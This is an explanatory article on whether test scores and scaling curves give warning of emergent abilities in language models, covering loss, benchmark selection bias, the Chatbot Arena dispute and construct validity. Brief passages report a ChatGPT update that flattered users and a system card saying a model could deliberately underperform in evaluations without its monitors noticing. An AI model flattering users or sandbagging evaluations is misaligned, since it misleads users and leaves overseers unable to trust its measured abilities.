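# Whether evaluation metrics reveal emergent capabilities in large learned systems

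## What is measured in a large model, and what counts as an emergent ability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using a very large body of text. Developers then find out what the model can do, mostly by scoring it on tests. The scores help them design the next model and decide whether to pay for a larger one or release a model to users (deployment). Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether these scores also give warning when a model gains a new ability or a new way of failing. They disagree about both the facts and what "emergent" means.

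### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model works with tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps", after which training should raise the probability of "over". The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1, and 4.61 for 0.01. The average penalty over many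 tokens is the loss, and lower is better. Training adjusts the parameters, batch by batch, to reduce the loss. Because the right answer is simply the next token in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can use enormous quantities of text. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper for physicists, puts the usual amount at between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens.

A model could lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so developers hold some text back and measure the loss there. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens. They also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, and found that loss on these texts improved in step with the ordinary test loss, with a roughly constant gap between the two. Improvements in held-out loss therefore extend to other kinds of text, but the loss still measures only prediction.

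This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the stages that usually follow. Instruction tuning comes next, with the same next-token objective but a much smaller and better set of examples. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward is a proxy for what the developer cares about. If training pushes a proxy too far, the quality it stands for can stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

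Researchers disagree about how much these later stages add. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that common methods mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try, and add little reasoning ability that the pre-trained model lacked. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) treats "reasoning models" as a new class of system, in which reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering amplify reasoning. The disagreement matters here because the best-known forecasting formulas describe only pre-training loss, which would not reflect an ability that a model acquires afterwards.

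### Benchmarks and metrics

Most users care about whether a model can add numbers or repair a program, not about its loss. Developers use benchmarks to measure such abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a number. Exact match, a common metric, gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. Multiple-choice grading gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

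A continuous metric changes gradually as the probabilities change. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right answer. If a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a larger one gives it 0.45, the Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.30 (lower is better). The multiple-choice grade stays at 0 because the larger model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

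The size of the test matters too. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines resolution as one divided by the number of test items. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a hundred-question test about nine times in ten, the same score as a model with no ability.

A score also depends on how the testers set the model up. They may put a few worked examples in front of the question (few-shot prompting), allow more computing time, or attach tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a system that acts on its own as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A test of such a system scores the model and harness together. Elicitation is the general term for testers' efforts to get a model to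 show what it can do, and a low score may mean only that they did too little of it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss, or another score, changes with model size, data or computing power. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, leaving out of the count the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary. Where neither data nor training time held a model back, its held-out loss followed a simple power law:

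L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant from the fit. The formula gives the following values. The right-hand column converts each loss back into a probability (e to the power −L), a kind of average of the model's probabilities for the correct token.

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
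| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |

A model with ten times as many parameters has 0.84 times the loss, and one with twice as many has 0.95 times the loss. The last row is an extrapolation, because it lies beyond the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained for this fit. Developers want such extrapolations so that they can estimate the loss of an expensive model before they pay for it.

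The formula's constants depend on the choice of tokens, and later fits have replaced the exact numbers. The curve must also flatten at some point, since no model can predict text perfectly. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power-law shape as still unclear. The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, but there is no settled theory of when it should stop, so anyone who extends the curve is assuming that the pattern will continue.

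### What the average leaves out

Loss averages over all the test text, and any one ability accounts for very little of it, so a model could suddenly learn an ability without visibly changing the loss curve. If three-digit addition makes up one token in a million, and a model goes from failing at it (a loss of 5 on those tokens) to doing it perfectly (a loss of 0), the overall loss falls by 0.000005. Doubling the size of a one-billion-parameter model lowers the overall loss by about 0.12, roughly 24,000 times as much.

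Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large models combine predictable loss on a broad body of text with unpredictable specific abilities, inputs and outputs. They compared the predictability of the loss to that of seasonal average temperatures, which are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day because single data points vary more than broad averages. The comparison explains how overall loss can change smoothly while specific abilities change abruptly. It doesn't explain why a particular ability should change at a particular model size, and Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why this happens. The comparison is also imperfect because daily temperatures fluctuate around an average, whereas an emergent ability is supposed to persist once it appears.

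A separate source of unpredictability is that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make the game discuss any topic. Outputs can also be unpredictable, even when the question is fixed. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant to say something offensive, it replied with a partly invented list of offences by other AI systems.

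Developers have reason to rely on the average. Ganguli and colleagues noted that lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, which makes investing in a larger model less risky. But they added that this does not imply that progress on any particular task is smooth, or that the tasks people usually measure are the only important ones.

### Emergent abilities

The word "emergent" came to machine learning from the study of complex systems, largely through the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. At each level of complexity, new properties appear that can't be found by extrapolating from a few particles. One of his examples compares three molecules. Ammonia, a tiny pyramid, turns itself inside out about 30 billion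 times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and does so at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never does. Superconductivity was harder to explain, and took physicists 30 years even though they already had every law they needed.

The molecules change gradually, and Anderson's general point does not require sudden change. In a 2022 essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp.

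*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted Steinhardt's wording into the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. The threshold for the same ability can vary between models. Wei and colleagues pointed to 14 tasks on which a Google model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while two older models with 137 and 175 billion did not. Better data or a better design may have made up for the newer model's smaller size.

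Schaeffer and colleagues later wrote that such abilities are interesting because they are sharp, in that they seem to change instantly from absent to present, and unpredictable, in that the scale at which they will appear is not known in advance. The short form of the definition mentions neither property. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy institute, gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five but developed them through many small improvements. Read literally, the short definition would count those abilities as emergent, although Wei and colleagues plainly meant to exclude gradual gains.

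Many writers use "emergent" far more loosely, for anything a model does that nobody planned. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, quotes an influential Stanford report that applied the word to behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and objects that this better describes a self-organising system. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list studies that call legal reasoning or a grasp of numbers emergent simply because developers did not explicitly train for them. As CSET observes, every ability of a network is emergent in this sense, because developers design only its basic structure and training procedure. A chatbot's unplanned habit of flattery would qualify even if it grew steadily with model size and appeared on every chart.

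Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter test than either, requiring a new and simpler description of what happens inside the network that predicts its behaviour without reference to individual parameters. This may well be the better scientific concept, but output scores alone can't settle whether it applies, even if they show a sudden rise on a benchmark or the lack of one. Wei and colleagues' definition is less ambitious but has the advantage that scores can be evidence for or against emergence as they define it.

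### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that an ability "emerged" can mean that its score jumped, that nobody could have predicted the jump, or that nobody had been measuring the ability. One of these can be true without the others. Ice melts abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. A score can also rise gradually in a way that nobody predicted.

CSET reports an example of this confusion. After Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps come from the choice of metric, the US House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues. But researchers devised the smoother metrics after seeing the jumps, so even if Schaeffer and colleagues are completely right, it remains unclear whether anyone could have predicted the jumps beforehand.

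Scaling curves give direct evidence of whether a score jumps as models grow, as does re-scoring the same outputs with another metric. Both methods depend on how many models there are to compare. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Across that 26-fold gap, a steep but gradual rise looks the same as a sudden jump. Controlled training runs can provide more points to compare, because researchers can test many checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive points in its training.

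The only proper test of whether an ability could have been predicted is a forecast made before the larger model's result was known and checked against it afterwards. A curve fitted to all the results at once shows that a regularity exists, but not that anyone could have found it from the smaller models. The forecast also has to be specific. A forecast that larger models will be better at arithmetic is likely to be right, but it is of little use to a developer who needs to know when a model will become reliable.

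If no test exists for an ability, no curve or forecast can reveal it. Evidence has to come from developers' accounts of what they test, outside audits of those tests, and experiments that vary the test conditions or optimize hard for a proxy measure. User reports and measurements of live traffic also help, but they usually arrive after release. CSET adds that a test can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, since someone may later find a better prompt. Deployment simulation looks for problems before release by having the model respond to real past conversations. It can reveal problems that no benchmark author thought of, but only if earlier users asked for something that brings them out.

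## What developers measure and what audits of those measures found

Before releasing a language model, a developer makes thousands of choices about data, design and training, most of them by comparing test scores. An ability that no test measures can influence those choices only by accident. Developers publish parts of this process, and since 2025 outside researchers have audited several of the tests.

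### Choosing on small runs

Developers first compare options on small models, because a full-size training run costs too much to repeat. They vary the network's design, the training data and settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), then use the best options in a larger model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how reliable this method is. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. The result depended on how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no law, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit one. A rough law appeared at 64 and an accurate one at 256.

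Small models need this much searching because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a handful of settings on a tiny model may therefore reject a good design because the settings were bad. Trying many settings is practical at this scale, since a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, if the data grow in proportion to model size.

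Extrapolating a long way is risky even after careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because small errors changed the estimated floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. This affected their comparison of two places to put a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size. One design scaled better over the sizes they tested. It stays ahead if the two designs share a floor, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and the other design overtakes it. The small runs couldn't show which assumption was right, so they relied on the trend near the data and on how hard each design was to tune.

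Comparing designs by loss makes sense because models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. This relationship doesn't hold when the data changes. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small runs for choosing designs and settings, but see only limited use for them in choosing data. This limitation matters because the choice of data probably strongly affects which abilities a model acquires.

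During the main training run, developers track the loss on held-out text. They can tell from a sudden rise that something has gone wrong, but they learn little about any one ability from a steady fall because the loss is an average, as explained earlier.

### From reward signals to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages in unusual detail. The company published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's answers on qualities such as whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

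The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals themselves. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for popularity, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and popularity 0.2, A wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B wins by 0.78 to 0.60. The signals haven't changed, but training now pushes the model toward answers like B. A team that tests each new signal separately can miss this effect. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had looked good individually had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

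OpenAI then tested the finished candidate in several ways. Offline evaluations, which need no live users, scored it on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, but also answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users.

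The safety tests could stop a launch, but OpenAI used its measurements of deception and hallucination (invented facts) mostly to track progress. Some expert testers thought the April update felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the offline scores and the A/B test looked good. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look fine.

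System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show how developers evaluate models as of 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a striking leap in ordinary benchmark scores before release. The leap led the company to withhold the model from general release and offer it to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The card also adds a largely qualitative section on users' experiences. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed it to, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI now also monitors the released model for misaligned behaviour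 whenever it uses tools.

Outsiders can have trouble checking these scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that filters blocked some prompts from independent testers and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. One of Anthropic's tools recorded the switch in a separate log event. A tester who missed that event would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

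### How picking the best inflates a score

At every stage, the developer keeps the candidate with the highest score. This makes the winning score too high, even if everybody is honest and the test is sound.

Suppose a developer tests twenty candidate models on 500 questions, and each model has a true accuracy of 70%. Chance will typically move each score up or down by about 2 percentage points, which is the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500). The highest of the twenty scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the developer will report about 74% for a model that would get 70% on fresh questions. The following table gives the average highest score for other numbers of candidates and for a longer test.

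| Equally good candidates | Best score, 500 questions | Best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 72.6% |

The calculation assumes that chance affects each candidate's score independently. If the candidates all answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together, and picking the highest scorer adds less to the result.

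Real candidates also differ in quality, so selection still helps. If their true accuracies vary as much as luck makes their scores vary, the best of twenty will score about 75.4% on average and have a true accuracy of about 72.7%, so about half of its apparent lead is real on average. The winning score alone doesn't show how much of a particular lead is real, but a second test on new questions would.

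Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected published scores up to March 2026 and found the top five coding models within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. With 500 tasks and scores near 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the models' ranking depends on differences smaller than the standard error. The same five models' scores spanned 9.1 points on a test of scientific reasoning.

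### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a positive strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, which is similar to the one used for chess ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

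In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 to see who was testing unnamed models. They found 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could see their private variants' scores and did not have to publish them.

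Singh and colleagues simulated how much this helps, but their figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes on even contests, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 variants should score a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

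Singh and colleagues also tested this on LMArena itself. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but noise is enough to let a developer raise its reported score by submitting several copies and reporting only the best.

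LMArena's stronger argument is that the effect of luck disappears as new users vote after release, so any lasting gain must come from a better model. It wrote that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that voters like best may not be the best for other uses. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. More votes on the customized version could have confirmed its score without providing much evidence about the model people could download.

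Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to test whether a developer could tune a model to the site's prompts. Arena contests supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the final training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed roughly level at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that another language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure what human voters would prefer. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain. MMLU tests knowledge, so the flat score there doesn't rule out a real improvement in conversation. Still, the experiment shows that a modest change in training data can double one score with little effect on another.

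The ranking also depends on which models continue to be compared. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in English had fallen from over 80% to nearly half. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift in tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order.

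Both sides had a stake in the argument, since several of the audit's authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena did change some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, developers may still test several private variants and receive the results privately. The site keeps a public list of retired models, and if a model was tested before release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes deal with the inflation caused by luck, but the policy doesn't address Willison's complaint that the discarded variants' scores stay hidden, although they would help people judge how well a developer builds models.

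### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Even without selection, a score can mislead if the test measures something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its results reflect the trait it is meant to measure. Benchmarks that ask questions about pictures include a striking example of a test that lacks it.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six such benchmarks without the images, and did not tell the models that the images were missing. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the absent picture in detail and reasoned from it. The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally scores 80% could keep over 60% of its accuracy by guessing. But luck explains only part of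 the result. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, while guessing would give 20%.

A chest X-ray benchmark gave the most extreme result. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model can read X-rays. The text-only model had presumably learned patterns in the benchmark's questions, including which answers are common.

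Benchmark designers know that models can answer some image questions without seeing the image. To find these questions, they often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image but asked the question as if it were there, so the usual check misses some of the faulty questions. They proposed a stricter check, which removes every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them.

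The stricter check also removes good questions. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would answer correctly on about half the questions, even in a flawless test (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). The remaining questions are also unusually hard. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on those left in MicroVQA, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned tests can only compare the models used in the cleaning, and they don't claim that models never use images.

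A good score on one test might therefore mean little, and combining many tests to find the abilities behind them can fail as well, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Researchers have borrowed a method from intelligence testing that looks for a few hidden factors to explain why people who do well on one test do well on others. Applied to language models, it tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen took a set of school tests, the main factor would be age. Such a factor predicts scores well, but developers can't use it to tell whether a model has gained a particular ability.

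Kearns's alternative treats size as one influence on a model's abilities, which in turn influence its scores, and allows for measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on scaling laws, but it still depends on existing tests.

Correcting a flawed metric can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. In October 2026, the operator of Arena changed one of its scores for AI agents, which measures how they handle failed computer commands. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old rules had counted some empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden by chained commands.

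### What the tests leave out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for subjects that benchmarks fail to cover. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns. An automatic procedure labels each pattern, for example "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions", and researchers treat the labelled pattern as a concept. Bohacek and colleagues measured how active each concept was while a model processed the items in a benchmark. If a concept was almost inactive across a set of benchmarks, they counted it as missing from that set.

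Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models and ten common benchmarks. For the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts (about 1%) were missing from all ten benchmarks, including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries in role-play was among the least covered concepts, and English football was among the most covered. The model scored worst on items that involved politely refusing a request or setting boundaries, and best on some that involved eagerness to help. The researchers suggest that gaps in the benchmarks and gaps in the model's abilities reinforce each other, since developers have little reason to fix a weakness that no popular test reveals.

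These findings are better treated as possible gaps to check than as measurements. Bohacek and colleagues note that a concept can have a low score because it happens to occur in hard questions. The ten benchmarks are also public, and a large developer's private tests may cover more. But some gaps are easy to confirm by hand. The method identified compilers and computer security as poorly covered in SWE-bench, and none of that benchmark's twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

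The method also can't find a concept that the model doesn't represent, which rules out abilities that only a later model will have. When it does find a gap, it labels the gap but doesn't describe what the model does there. Developers' documents and outside audits can establish what a developer scores and how much selection or a leaky test inflates the result, but they likewise can't describe behaviour that nobody has tested. When OpenAI approved its April 2025 update, it was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but its release process had no test for flattery. An auditor with the full list of tests could have spotted the omission, but somebody had to talk to the model to find out how it flattered people.

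## Scaling curves that show abilities appearing suddenly

A benchmark can test an ability and still give developers little warning before that ability appears. The first widely cited evidence for this came from scaling curves, which plot test scores against model scale. In the early 2020s, researchers drew these curves mostly from models that companies had already trained for other purposes, so they were limited to the sizes that existed.

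### Reading a scaling curve

Each point on the curve shows one model's score on a task, plotted against a measure of scale, usually the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. For models of that period, this number is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. Training computation can differ by a factor of 100,000 between models on the same graph, so researchers use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor.

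### The best-known jumps

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 as a series of eight models and tested each on 2,000 random problems per arithmetic task. They put worked examples in the prompt and accepted only exact answers. Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. A 1% score on 2,000 problems is about 20 correct answers, so the low scores can't be explained by too few test problems. Memorisation can't explain the 80% score either. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems in the training data, and the model often made mistakes like failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

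The table compares this case with three others that researchers often cite. Gopher is a DeepMind model series, PaLM is a Google model series, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, which covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question.

| Task and series | Last model before the jump | First model after it | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | 13 billion: 8% | 175 billion: 80% | 13 |
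| MMLU, Gopher | 7 billion: about 25% (chance) | 280 billion: 60% | 39 |
| Writing short programs, a Google series | 68 billion: 6% | 138 billion: 13% | 2 |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 62 billion: chance | 540 billion: above chance | 9 |

The last column matters as much as the scores. DeepMind had no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so the graph can't show how abruptly the MMLU score rose. The programming series has the most closely spaced model sizes and the smallest rise. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), nobody can say exactly how large a model must be to have an ability, partly because researchers test models at so few sizes. They often tested PaLM, for example, at only three.

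The logarithmic axis also affects how sudden a rise looks. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so the largest took 13.6 times as much computing power as the 13-billion-parameter one. If accuracy were proportional to computing power and reached 80% at the top, the 13-billion-parameter model would score 5.9% and the 2.7-billion one 1.2%. The measured scores, 8% and under 1%, are close to this. The points lie close to a straight line on an ordinary axis but form what Ganguli and colleagues call a "hockey stick" on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis is still a sensible choice for developers, who plan new models as multiples of old ones. Anyone who had seen only the smaller models would also have had only near-zero scores to extrapolate from.

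A flat scaling curve can mislead researchers, as it did with Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a bidirectional model of similar size. PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so beating chance didn't require a bidirectional model.

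### How common the jumps were

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench (a collection of more than 200 tests by many contributors), 51 MMLU subjects, and some individual tasks and prompting methods. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 48 first rose above chance in the largest model of a series (GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Google's PaLM with 540 billion, or Google's LaMDA with 137 billion). For these 48 tasks, the "jump" is a single point at the end of the curve.

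The list of emergent tasks also depends on judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand after the results were available, because any rule for what counts as "near-random" would have been somewhat arbitrary. They classed nearly 60 tasks as smoothly improving, including several versions of simple arithmetic, but classed "modified arithmetic" as emergent. They also classed naming chemical elements as smoothly improving, although that task scored high on the BIG-Bench project's own numerical measure of sudden improvement, according to the survey by Berti and colleagues. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task improved suddenly. Arithmetic, the source of the most famous example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

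The same models can improve smoothly on some tasks and suddenly on others. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on unscrambling words, and scores on most of those tasks grew gradually with model size. The largest model removed stray punctuation from words 67% of the time, but no model could read a word spelled backwards.

### Methods that help only large models

Wei and colleagues extended the definition to techniques that help large models but have no effect on small ones or make them worse. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena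 in Large Language Models* that the largest model scored 57% with this method on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems.

Chain of thought begins to help at the model size where scores with it overtake scores without it. If scores with it start lower but rise faster, the curves will cross at some size even if both are smooth. This threshold is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden change in the model than a jump in a single curve.

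The model size at which an ability appears also depends heavily on training. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit addition, rather than only prompting them to, it helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting began to help LaMDA with word problems only at 68 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many, although the tasks differ in difficulty. Similarly, one team found that instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion, but another soon got it to work at 11 billion with a different network design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

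### Progress that the scores missed

Wei and colleagues also checked whether small models were making any progress before a jump. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters had scored near the bottom of the scale, and measured the loss on the correct answers instead. On all six, the loss improved throughout the range in which the ordinary scores had stayed flat. Schaeffer and colleagues later based a broader argument on this difference between metrics.

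*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes smooth improvement in the loss on arithmetic answers, but distinct stages in how models of increasing size answered questions about the first and second US presidents. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, apparently having learned that the answer was a president but not which one, and only the largest got both right.

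Lower loss doesn't always mean that a model is closer to solving the task. On the three multiple-choice tasks in Wei and colleagues' check, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. Its average loss is 2.31. A model that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69, but it is no better at picking the right one. The probabilities of right and wrong answers began to separate only at the scale where accuracy rose. On the three tasks where the models wrote their own answers, the loss curve also bent at about the point where the score began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ordinary scores had hidden real improvement, but that they could not use the loss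 to predict when a jump would come.

### Curves that go the wrong way

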